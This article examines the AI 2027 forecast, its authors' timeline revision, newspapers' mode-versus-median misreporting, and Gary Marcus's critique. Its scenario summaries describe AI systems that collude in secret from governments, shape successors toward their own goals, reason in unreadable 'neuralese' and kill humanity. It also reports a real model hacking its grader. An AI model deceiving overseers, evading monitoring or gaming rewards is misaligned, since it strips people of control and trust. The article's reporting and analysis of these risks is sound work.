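# Reactions from critics and AI safety researchers to the AI 2027 timeline revision

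## What did the AI Futures Project revise, and by how much?

AI 2027 is a forecast, written as a story, in which AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027 and far exceeds human ability in every field by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, and the group also published long technical supplements to justify the dates. On 31 December 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model, a new quantitative model of AI progress, with forecast dates some years later. Newspapers reported the change in January 2026, and journalists, sceptics and AI safety researchers then argued over what it meant.

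The size of the revision depends on which figure is compared. A single milestone can have a most likely year, a median, a figure from the model and a personal forecast from each author, and these can differ by years. The figure with the longest record is each author's own median for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Kokotajlo's moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's by about three and a half, from 2031 to the start of 2035.

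### The scenario and its readers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would plausibly come next, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

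In AI 2027, the AI agents of 2025 are unreliable personal assistants, while less publicized coding agents start to change how programmers work. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the learned numbers that make up the trained system. In March, thousands of Agent-2 copies help OpenBrain make the advances that lead to Agent-3, which codes better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which the AI Futures Project equates with 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only about four times faster, because other parts of research slow it down and each extra coder adds less than the last.

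From there AI does more and more of the research that produces the next AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), one of the supplements, has AI matching the best human AI researchers in August 2027, far surpassing them in November and reaching superintelligence in December. Those dates belong to the "race" ending, in which OpenBrain continues despite signs that its AI has goals of its own. American and Chinese superintelligences make a deal that they keep secret from their governments, robots take over the economy, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee that oversees OpenBrain votes to hold back. Outside researchers catch the newest system, Agent-4, trying to shape its successor to serve its own aims. The company shuts it down and builds systems that people can inspect, and humanity survives and settles the solar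 system.

People took this seriously partly because of "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason in text before they answer. Alexander opened his launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, with the essay, and he also listed some misses. The chip controls came in late 2022, while Kokotajlo had put them in mid-2024, and the expected rise in AI propaganda never came. Alexander was promoting a project he had worked on, so readers should discount his praise somewhat. But Clara Collier, who went through the essay with Kokotajlo for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), also called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo told her that he had overestimated how fast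 new chip factories would open and had been somewhat lucky to get the exact years right. His record is therefore better evidence that he can predict which developments will come than that he can predict their timing, which was the subject of the January 2026 dispute.

The scenario reached well beyond people who follow AI forecasting. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, recommended it while noting that nobody can know the future. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

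### What the dates are dates of

Five milestones recur in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The headline milestone in April 2025 was the superhuman coder. In December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced it with the Automated Coder and loosened some of the older definitions.

- Automated Coder (AC): AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. The test is whether the company, with every human coder gone, would get on as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI.
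- Superhuman coder (SC): AI that does the work of the company's best coders, much faster and in many copies. Using 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run thirty times as many agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than its top coder.
- Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): AI that can fully automate AI research and development. Besides code this takes what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In April 2025 the definition also demanded thirtyfold speed and numbers. The December version asks only for a match with the best human researchers.
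- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a working test, such a system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.
- Superintelligence (ASI): AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group fixes "much better" as twice the distance that separates the best human from the median professional.

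When Kokotajlo and Lifland give a date for AGI, they mean TED-AI, which is a later and larger milestone than automated coding, so dates for the two are not interchangeable. Dates for AC and SC are not interchangeable either. AC is the easier coding milestone, and with Lifland's settings the new model predicts AC roughly a year before SC, so comparing an old SC date with a new AC date makes the revision look smaller than it was. In this literature, a "timeline" is a forecast of when a milestone will arrive, and "takeoff" is the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence.

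The statistical terms caused more confusion than the milestones. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland defines the mode as the year in which a milestone is most likely to arrive, and the median as the date by which it has a 50% chance of having arrived. The two coincide in a symmetrical forecast, but AI forecasts are lopsided because a milestone cannot arrive in the past and could take a very long time. In December 2025 Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid 2027, 50% by mid 2032 and 90% by 2085, so the 10% date is five years before his median and the 90% date is more than fifty years after it. This skew puts the most likely year well before the median. A forecaster can therefore name 2027 as the most likely year and still think the milestone will probably arrive later.

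An all-things-considered forecast is a person's own view after adjusting the model's output for whatever the model leaves out. Each author enters his own values for the model's many inputs, a good number of which are educated guesses. The group can then run the model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and take the median result, or run it once with every input at its middle value, and the two methods sometimes give different results. Lifland then moved his AC median later, from the model's late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and because training data might run short. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides. He wrote that the model clashed with his intuition, which was still roughly the events of AI 2027 with a year or two added, and that he was mostly going with the model.

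### The forecasts before and after

At publication, 2027 was the authors' mode. Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and told readers that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The story stayed in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander said other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and he suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast outcome. This qualification was public from the first day, but a reader who opened only the scenario could easily miss it. On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's front page saying that 2027 had been the mode and that their medians were longer. In August 2026 Lifland still treated the distinction a little loosely, telling the podcast AXRP, in *50* (2026), that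 one could debate whether "most likely" had meant the median or the mode.

The table keeps the two men's own forecasts apart from the output of the model. The model's figures all use Lifland's settings.

| Whose figure | Milestone | April 2025 | December 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's own median | AGI (TED-AI) | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's own median | AGI (TED-AI) | 2031 | January 2035 |
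| Kokotajlo's own median | Automated coding | 2028 (SC) | Late 2029 (AC) |
| Lifland's own median | Automated coding | 2030 (SC) | Mid 2032 (AC) |
| Model output | SC | January 2027 or September 2028 | December 2031 |
| Model output | AC | None | Late 2030 |

The April forecast has two dates for SC because the group ran the model under two assumptions about how the time horizon grows. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The evaluator METR tracks it for coding. The old model reaches SC in January 2027 if the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, and in September 2028 if it grows exponentially.

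Sources differ on one figure in the table, Lifland's earlier AC median. The December post gave mid 2032, while *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives early 2032. The update's charts compare the April forecasts with a set labelled 26 January 2026, so Lifland may have moved his median a few months earlier during January. Mid 2032 is the right figure for when the model was released, and early 2032 for just before the April update. The difference does not affect the dispute.

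The personal medians moved less than the model did. With all inputs at their middle values, the model's date for SC moved later by between 3.25 and 5 years. The authors attributed most of that shift to better modelling rather than new evidence, chiefly better modelling of how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated. Lifland had never fully believed the old model. Its two versions gave median SC dates of 2027 and 2028, but he chose 2030 because models of this sort generally leave things out. His estimate therefore already included part of the correction when the new model gave a later date.

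Lifland and Kokotajlo had been revising their views since the spring, and most of the change in their personal forecasts also came before the AI Futures Project published its new model on 31 December 2025. Lifland had made corrections to the old model as early as 7 May, in an update to the group's *Timelines Forecast*, and by July his AGI median was 2033. In November, after seeing intermediate results from the new model, he moved it to 2035. Kokotajlo's forecast was the end of 2029 by August and "around 2030" in November. Between November and January, neither moved by more than about half a year.

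Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast back by about two and a half years. In April 2025 he expected AGI in a little over three years, and in January 2026 he expected it in almost five. Lifland's expected wait went from about six years to nine. Both waits grew by about half, even though nine months had passed between the forecasts. These revisions are meaningful, but small compared with the ones both forecasters had made before.

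| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| February 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |

The oldest entries are reconstructions. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 on the forecasting site Metaculus, which Lifland later read as a median of perhaps 2070. The figure for early 2020 has a similar origin. Kokotajlo's November 2020 forecast of 2030 was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI, so the forty-year drop between 2018 and the end of 2020 is partly due to a change of question. The record is firmer from late 2022. Kokotajlo's forecast stayed at 2027 for two years, then moved later in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 came out, largely because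 Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, had persuaded him. He had therefore moved in both directions before publication, but his moves towards earlier dates were much larger. Lifland's forecasts followed the same pattern with later dates: 2060 in 2021, 2050 in mid-2022, 2038 at the start of 2024, 2031 when AI 2027 appeared, and 2035 in both November 2025 and January 2026.

The group also revised its view of takeoff, which got much less press attention. In April 2025 the group's median for the time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence was about a year. The new model predicts a slower takeoff. With Lifland's settings, it gives a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised those to 30% and 60% because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. A reader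 who had discussed the model with him wrote in a comment on the forum copy of the announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), that Lifland's median for this stretch was two years and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half.

### The order of events

- 3 April 2025: the AI Futures Project publishes AI 2027. The mode is 2027, and the medians for AGI are 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland).
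- November 2025: Kokotajlo writes in a post that events are running somewhat slower than the scenario and that he now says "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". People who replied to this post had not seen the new model.
- 31 December 2025: the group releases the AI Futures Model, together with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's adjusted forecasts.
- January 2026: the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror report the change, in several cases by setting the old mode against a new median.
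- Late January 2026: the group publishes its clarification, with the dated list of both men's medians going back to 2018.

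## Why did news reports say superintelligence had moved from 2027 to 2034?

The move from 2027 to 2034 that most people heard about compared dates from two different sources, and neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland had changed his forecast for superintelligence in that way. AI 2027 has superintelligence arriving in 2027, which was also its authors' most likely year for AGI. The 2034 date for superintelligence came from a single run of the AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs, which the model's website displayed by default in early January 2026. The gap of about seven years is roughly twice the change in Lifland's median for AGI and nearly three times the change in Kokotajlo's.

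### The coverage in January 2026

The reports appeared between 6 January and mid-January. In its clarification, the AI Futures Project named articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, and its list of errors also mentions the Washington Post. The Mirror promised in its headline to reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity".

The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* was one of the more careful articles. It correctly said that the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to automate coding. It then reported "about a three-year delay to the process", with superintelligence in 2034. Those figures are inconsistent, because AI 2027 has superintelligence arriving in December 2027, and a three-year delay would move that to the end of 2030.

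The three-year figure probably came from the AI Futures Project's own announcement. An audio version of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* keeps the original wording, which says the new model predicts "about 3 years longer timelines to full coding automation" than the old one. The project later changed this to "about 3-5 years" on its blog. Both figures cover only coding automation, while the 2034 date also includes a slower takeoff. In the AI 2027 story, a superhuman coder appears in March 2027 and superintelligence follows nine months later. With Lifland's inputs, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031 and superintelligence two to three years after that. Nearly five years of the apparent delay therefore come from coding and about two from takeoff.

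Trade sites ran the same story on 7 January. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described Kokotajlo and his collaborators as "backpedaling" and put superintelligence "closer to 2034". TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) gave 2034 too, although its subheading gave 2030. The two articles do not confirm each other, because they quote two of the same experts and cite the same OpenAI target, and TechCentral.ie credits another outlet, Business AM, for its text. Both use the phrase "fully autonomous coding", as do the Independent and Inc, although the forecasters' milestones were the superhuman coder and the Automated Coder. The reporters were probably working from one another or from a common source, so a single misreading could have spread to all of them.

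Inc's version was the furthest from the original. In a copy that a blog posted on 19 January, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opens by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. AI 2027 contains no such prediction, and even in its race ending, the AI does not kill people until 2030. The month may have come from the scenario's publication date, April 2025.

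### Had the authors been confident of 2027?

In its first correction, the AI Futures Project said the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that its members were confident a milestone would arrive in 2027. It said they had never been confident of this and could not confidently predict any specific year.

The record supports them. Alexander told readers about the later medians on the day of the launch. When the January coverage began, the note calling 2027 the "most likely" year had been on the scenario's front page for more than six weeks, and reporters who opened AI 2027 to write about the revision could have read the correction there.

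Some outlets did report the uncertainty. TechCentral.ie wrote that the original date had been a probabilistic estimate. eWeek tried to do the same but introduced a new mistake by reporting that Kokotajlo had called 2027 "only a central estimate". He had written that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication, so their central estimates, in the usual sense of medians, were later.

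The misreading was still easy to make. On the same front page, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario "our best guess" and give their goal as "predictive accuracy". They also call the task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. These statements are consistent because a best guess can still be unlikely, but most newspaper readers do not think of a best guess that way.

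### How a most likely year became a delay

The second correction matters most for the size of the reported delay. The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the group's old modal forecast with the new model's output. The Washington Post also compared the old modal forecast with new medians that Kokotajlo had posted on X.

A hypothetical forecast shows why this goes wrong. It gives a milestone these chances of arriving in each of the next five years, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over the decades after 2030.

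| Year | Chance of arriving in that year | Chance of having arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 13% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |

The most likely year is 2027, because every other year has less than a 16% chance. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. If a newspaper reports 2027 in April and then 2030 in January, readers will see a three-year delay, even though both years come from the same unchanged forecast. The forecaster thought all along that the milestone had a 76% chance of arriving after 2027.

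Now suppose the forecaster moves every number in the table one year later. The mode becomes 2028 and the median 2031. A reader who compares the old mode with the new median finds a four-year delay, although the forecast moved by only one year.

A similar distortion affected the real forecasts, and it was larger for Lifland than for Kokotajlo. When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, only a year after the mode, while Lifland's was 2031. Comparing 2027 with Lifland's January 2026 median of 2035 gives a delay of seven or eight years, but about half of that gap already existed when AI 2027 was published.

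### Whose date was 2034?

In a third correction, the AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had implied that the website's default dates were Kokotajlo's. The site had a notice in its top left corner explaining that the defaults used Lifland's inputs. After the articles appeared, the group switched the default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

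The model's date for superintelligence depends heavily on its inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 of them, and the two men prefer different values for some. METR's note, published in February, after the switch, gives the AI Futures Model's date for superintelligence as about mid 2031. If that was the new default, as seems likely, then changing from one author's guesses to the other's moved the displayed date by about three years, as much as the whole delay the Independent reported.

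Kokotajlo had already tried to separate his view from Lifland's. When a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement said the Automated Coder forecast had shifted from 2027 to 2031, Kokotajlo replied that "for me the shift is more like from 2027 to 2029", because he and Lifland preferred different settings.

The charge fits Inc better than The Independent. The Independent attributed 2034 to the group's "new modelling", not directly to Kokotajlo, and gave his own prediction as "around 2030". Its readers could not have known, however, that the modelling used Lifland's inputs. Inc wrote, "Now, Kokotajlo forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034", yet the authors listed Inc only under the first correction.

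The 2034 date was not Lifland's forecast either. It came from running the website's model once with every input at its median, which can give a very different answer from the median of many runs. In another invented example, a project has two steps, one after the other, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. If both steps take their median time of two years, the project takes four. But in five of the nine equally likely combinations, at least one step takes nine years, so the project takes at least ten years. The median for the whole project is therefore ten years.

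The real model shows a gap in the same direction. Lifland wrote in the clarification that his own median for AGI, January 2035, was a year and a half earlier than the model's, which puts the model's median at about mid-2036. Superintelligence comes after AGI, so the model's median for it must be later still, yet the single run reaches it in 2034. Kokotajlo expected AGI by the end of 2030 and a fast takeoff after it, so the headline date was later than he expected, but it was earlier than Lifland's median even for AGI.

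### The quotation from November

Several reports also gave the wrong reason for the change. The Independent wrote that Kokotajlo was "explaining the revision" when he posted on X that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". eWeek quoted the same line in its account of the "recent update". The post begins with "Yep!", as a reply would, and the AI Futures Project's list of forecasts dates it to November 2025, at least a month before the group released the model.

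The date matters because the quotation suggests that the authors moved their dates in response to disappointing AI progress. This was part of Kokotajlo's view in November, but most of the model's shift came from corrections to the modelling. The old model, for example, did not account for software research getting harder as the easy improvements run out.

### The authors' share of the blame

In its clarification, the AI Futures Project accepted some responsibility. It called the comparison of its old mode with its new median "wrong, but tricky", because it had not given its new mode or its old medians much prominence. It added that people other than the journalists had also struggled to follow the change.

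The group could have conceded more. The opening paragraph of the December announcement gave the shift in the model's date for automated coding but no one's personal median, and the section comparing the old and new models used only Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's own forecast differed between the two copies of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. In the forum copy, he moves the model's dates a year later, which makes his median for the Automated Coder 2030 instead of 2029. In the blog copy, he keeps the model's median. His reply about "2027 to 2029" also started from the scenario's year, although his own median for automated coding in April 2025 had been 2028. This shorthand was harmless in a comment thread, but the group later corrected the same comparison when newspapers made it.

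One of the AI Futures Project's own readers also made the comparison, commenting under its announcement that the headline was "a 4 year delay from 2027 to 2031" and that such a drastic change had somewhat reduced trust in the forecasters. This reader had followed the project closely enough to list the scenario's predictions for 2027. If readers this familiar with the project took the old date to be 2027, general reporters on a deadline were likely to make the same mistake.

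The group wrote to each publication's contact address to ask for corrections. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article. The group did not name the outlet or publish the outlet's reasons, so only the group's account of the exchange is available. A reader advised writing directly to the reporters and their editors, since a general contact address is a poor way to reach them.

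The newspapers were right about the main point, that the forecasts had become longer. The authors said so themselves, and the change was large enough to deserve a news story. The Independent's "about a three-year delay" falls between the actual changes in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, though the figure originally referred to something else. A report that gave only the three years and left out 2034 would have been roughly correct.

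But the 2034 date kept circulating. On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, on the small site Auton AI News, that Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI in January "from 2027 to 2034". Voss presented the website's 2034 date for superintelligence as Kokotajlo's personal median for AGI, and the old mode of 2027 as his previous median. The story was also out of date, because Kokotajlo had been moving his forecasts earlier since April. Four weeks later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

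## Who called AI 2027 science fiction, and is the charge sound?

In January 2026, newspapers reprinted the phrase "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo" from Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of claims that language models are close to human intelligence. He wrote it in May 2025, at least seven months before the AI Futures Project released its new model, and was describing one step in the AI 2027 story. He also called the whole scenario fiction, and its authors agree in one sense, because they never expected events to follow the story in detail. Being fiction in that sense damages the forecast much less than the label suggests, and the calculation Marcus used to support the label does not work.

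### Where the phrase came from

The Independent reported that Marcus had called the scenario's "narrative" science fiction and had compared AI 2027 to a Netflix thriller. In eWeek's paraphrase, he dismissed Kokotajlo's more dire scenarios as speculative fiction. Neither outlet dated the remarks, so readers could easily mistake them for his reaction to the revision.

Marcus's *The “AI 2027” Scenario* uses the phrase to describe the transition to Agent-3, the system that codes better than any human in March 2027. He called the scenario as a whole "a work of fiction, not a work of science." The Independent therefore applied the phrase more broadly than he had, but did not misrepresent his opinion of the story. It left out his praise. Marcus welcomed the aim of alarming people into action, though he feared that such stories speed up the race. He called the supplement on timelines "thoughtful"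 and found in it a decent argument that superhuman coding might come by 2027. He also wrote that he couldn't "absolutely promise" that AGI would not arrive within ten years.

### Was there a mechanism behind Agent-3?

Marcus's main technical complaint is that AI 2027 describes five increasingly impressive AI systems without explaining how anyone builds them. He says Agent-2 gets better "by magic", Agent-3 comes from breakthroughs that remind him of Star Trek, and Agent-4 makes algorithmic advances that the scenario never describes. He argues that AI 2027 turns to politics where it should give a technical explanation, so that readers learn about Agent-3 from a briefing to the President.

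The science fiction charge is unfair to Agent-3. Its builders rely on two breakthroughs, and Kokotajlo and colleagues explain each in an appendix. The first is "neuralese". Language models usually reason by writing out their thoughts as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and reading them back. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries log2(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, roughly as much as a single number inside the model. But the model's layers pass one another lists of several thousand such numbers. Neuralese feeds one of those lists back to the early layers instead of a token, which could carry over 1,000 times as much information from one step of reasoning to the next, but people could no longer read the reasoning.

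Researchers at Meta had built a version of this in 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that, to their knowledge, no leading company used it in its best models, probably because it makes training less efficient. They forecast that the trade-off would improve by April 2027, but they also list alternatives. In one, AI keeps thinking in readable English, which would make their story "importantly different and more optimistic".

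The second breakthrough is iterated distillation and amplification. A company first uses far more computing power than usual on each problem, for example by running many copies of a model and keeping the best answers. It then trains a new model to reach those answers quickly and with less computing power, and repeats the process with the new model. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as an example. Marcus wrote "whatever that is" after the word neuralese, although AI 2027 linked to explanations of both breakthroughs directly below the passage he was mocking.

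He makes a better point about Agent-2. Companies can generate endless practice problems in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. He argues that nobody knows how to do the same for the effects of a 30% tariff on the world economy or the course of a drone war between India and Pakistan. The appendix on distillation has the same gap. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that early versions of the method worked on tasks with checkable answers, then simply state that by 2027 models have become good enough at judging "more subjective things", such as the quality of a piece of work. So "mumbo jumbo" is wrong, since both techniques are clearly defined and have working precedents, but AI 2027 assumes the advance that its story most depends on.

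AI 2027 gives no mechanism for Agent-4 and Agent-5, and it could hardly give one, because anyone who could describe the algorithms that AI will discover after it overtakes human researchers would already have discovered them. The authors compare their position to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They instead describe a feedback loop and estimate its speed: Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster and later doubles its pace, Agent-2 triples it, and Agent-3 quadruples it. A forecast can rest on a rate of progress without naming the inventions behind it, as forecasts of solar panel prices do, but it is then only as reliable as its numbers. Marcus said less about the numbers, though he called METR's time-horizon graph flawed and objected that the authors let every exponential trend continue indefinitely.

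He also objected to the claim that training gives AI "drives", saying that no language model had them in any deep sense. This is partly a dispute over words. AI 2027 puts "drives" in quotation marks and invites readers to replace "understands" with "behaves as if it understands". Its story requires only the behaviour, and it cites a real example in which OpenAI caught a model cheating its grading system during training, partly because the model had written "let's hack" in its reasoning.

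### Four in 100 billion

Marcus calls the scenario "a house of improbable longshots" and complains that the authors gave no probabilities for them. His examples include reliable AI agents, neuralese, particular political choices and humans who give up without a fight. He then supposes that the story needs eight such steps, gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous, and multiplies them:

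0.05^8 ≈ 3.9 × 10^-11

That is about 4 in 100 billion. He concludes that he is vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

This multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent, meaning that the success of one doesn't change the chance of the next. Marcus assumed independence "for simplicity". Without that assumption, the chance of the whole chain is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Those later chances should be much higher than 5%, because the steps have common causes. If AI is already speeding up AI research a great deal by the end of 2025, a much better AI researcher in 2027 is no longer very unlikely. Lifland made a similar point on AXRP, saying that early automation of coding would be a sign of a fast takeoff, because both depend on how much computing power and algorithmic progress it takes to make AI more capable.

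The table shows how much the result depends on this one assumption. All the inputs are invented, as Marcus's were.

| Chance of the first step | Chance of each later step, given those before | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.000000004% |
| 5% | 30% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.14% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% |

Multiplying Marcus's 5% for the first step by his 60% for each of the others gives 0.14%, or about 1 in 700. That is some 36 million times his figure, but the full story is still very unlikely even with the arithmetic corrected.

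Marcus's doubts about the first step have held up poorly. He expected research agents to spend years as demos that still needed debugging. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year at its current rate. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI was helping a lot with coding but less with other parts of AI research. It put overall progress on the scenario's measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group was grading its own predictions, but the result was not especially flattering.

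Marcus's calculation also treats a late prediction as a wrong one. His eight steps count only if they all happen "as advertised", so a scenario that came true two years late would score zero. Yet Marcus himself wrote that if good research agents did not arrive by the end of 2025, the rest of the story would move back. The AI Futures Project calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

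Marcus also applies the figure to one detailed ending, in which human-like pets have replaced humanity within a decade, as at the close of the race ending. AI could escape human control in many other ways, and the overall chance that it does is the sum of the chances of all these outcomes. Suppose a takeover has a 20% chance, and a writer adds five independent details that are each as likely as not. The detailed story has a chance of 0.2 × 0.5^5, or about 0.6%, but the chance of a takeover is still 20%. An equally detailed sceptic's account of the next ten years would be just as improbable.

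Marcus's appeal to history is more persuasive than his arithmetic. He recalls promises in 2012 of driverless cars for everyone by 2017, and assurances in 2023 that companies would soon stop chatbots from making things up. Forecasters who ignore this record deserve criticism, but forecasters have also been too cautious. In 2022, according to the AI Futures Project's list of past forecasts, Lifland wrote that he and others had "badly underestimated" AI progress on two standard tests. In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected AI companies to earn about half of what they did, though they overestimated AI's score on a leading coding test. This history supports wide forecasts but doesn't justify treating an early date as almost impossible.

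### A scenario and a forecast

Marcus's argument about how people read stories is stronger. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described an outspoken woman named Linda who had cared about social justice as a student. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Adding detail to a story can make people more likely to believe it even though it never makes the story more probable.

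AI 2027 is full of detail, and Scott Alexander rewrote it to be engaging. His co-authors say on the front page that "the fun parts of the story are his". In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, S.K. quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who complained that the techno-thriller material about China overshadowed the message about safety.

A forecast assigns probabilities to different outcomes, while a scenario follows a single path. A scenario can be worth writing even if it is unlikely, and Kokotajlo and colleagues compare theirs to US military exercises about a war over Taiwan. But they call AI 2027 a "scenario forecast" on its website, so readers could not easily tell which parts were predictions.

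In August 2026 Lifland drew the line more clearly. He told AXRP that on the most important points, such as the timeline, whether AI would be misaligned (have goals its makers did not intend) and how far the government would get involved, the authors had tried to write what they thought most likely. Many of the specifics were different:

- **The AI's exact goals.** Lifland recalled giving the version in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.
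- **One dominant company.** OpenAI seemed to be ahead when he began the first draft in early 2024. By publication the authors suspected that the race would be closer, but changing this would have meant rewriting the whole story.
- **The safety techniques.** The authors thought the methods OpenBrain tries were plausible, but had no confidence that companies would use those particular ones.
- **The date of the takeover.** They had no strong view on why the AI should wait two years after becoming superintelligent.
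- **Human extinction.** Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, because keeping people alive would cost it little. Many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story.

Choosing the most likely event at every point would not have solved the problem. Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome would leave it out every month, yet the chance of it happening at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97^36, or about two in three. A realistic story needs some surprises, even though the particular ones it includes will probably be wrong.

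Marcus also guessed that the authors did not derive their story from a mathematical exercise but set out to dramatise a nightmare. The first part was largely correct. According to Lifland, the forecasts of computing power were made early and used directly in the story, but most of the work on timelines and takeoff came later and served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning. The date came from Kokotajlo's median when drafting began. The second part fits the record less well. The authors also tried for some time to write a happier ending that depended less on luck, but gave up because they could not make it realistic.

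Marcus's complaint about missing probabilities holds for only part of the project. The authors published a full range of dates for the superhuman coder, and Marcus himself pointed out that only one of the three forecasts on their chart gave even a 50% chance by 2027. His objection holds up best on misalignment, on which the frightening part of the story depends. The group had written a supplement listing the goals an AI might have, but it had no model of alignment like those for timelines and takeoff, and relied on its own judgement for whether the AI would turn against people. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked how they had decided that the AI would be misaligned, Lifland said it was probably just the team's median view from the start. He added that he was "generally confused" about the chances of alignment going well.

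### Two verdicts from January 2026

Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, doubted that intelligence would turn into power so easily. According to eWeek on 7 January, Castagna argued that even a superintelligent system would have to fit into military and government institutions built over decades, which would be far messier than the scenarios suggest.

Castagna's objection does not affect the first part of the takeoff, which happens inside one company and needs little outside help. It matters more for 2028 and after, when AI advises governments and directs a vast industrial build-up. AI 2027 does allow for some friction. In its story, procurement rules slow the Pentagon's adoption of OpenBrain's systems in 2026, and the American and Chinese governments later set up special zones where robots can build without the usual restrictions. Lifland expects competition to overcome most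 of the remaining resistance, since officials who see others getting far more done with AI will feel pressure to use it too. That is plausible, but the story has AI making nearly all of OpenBrain's strategic decisions within months and spreading through the government soon after. Castagna's argument is a good reason to expect the spread through government to take longer.

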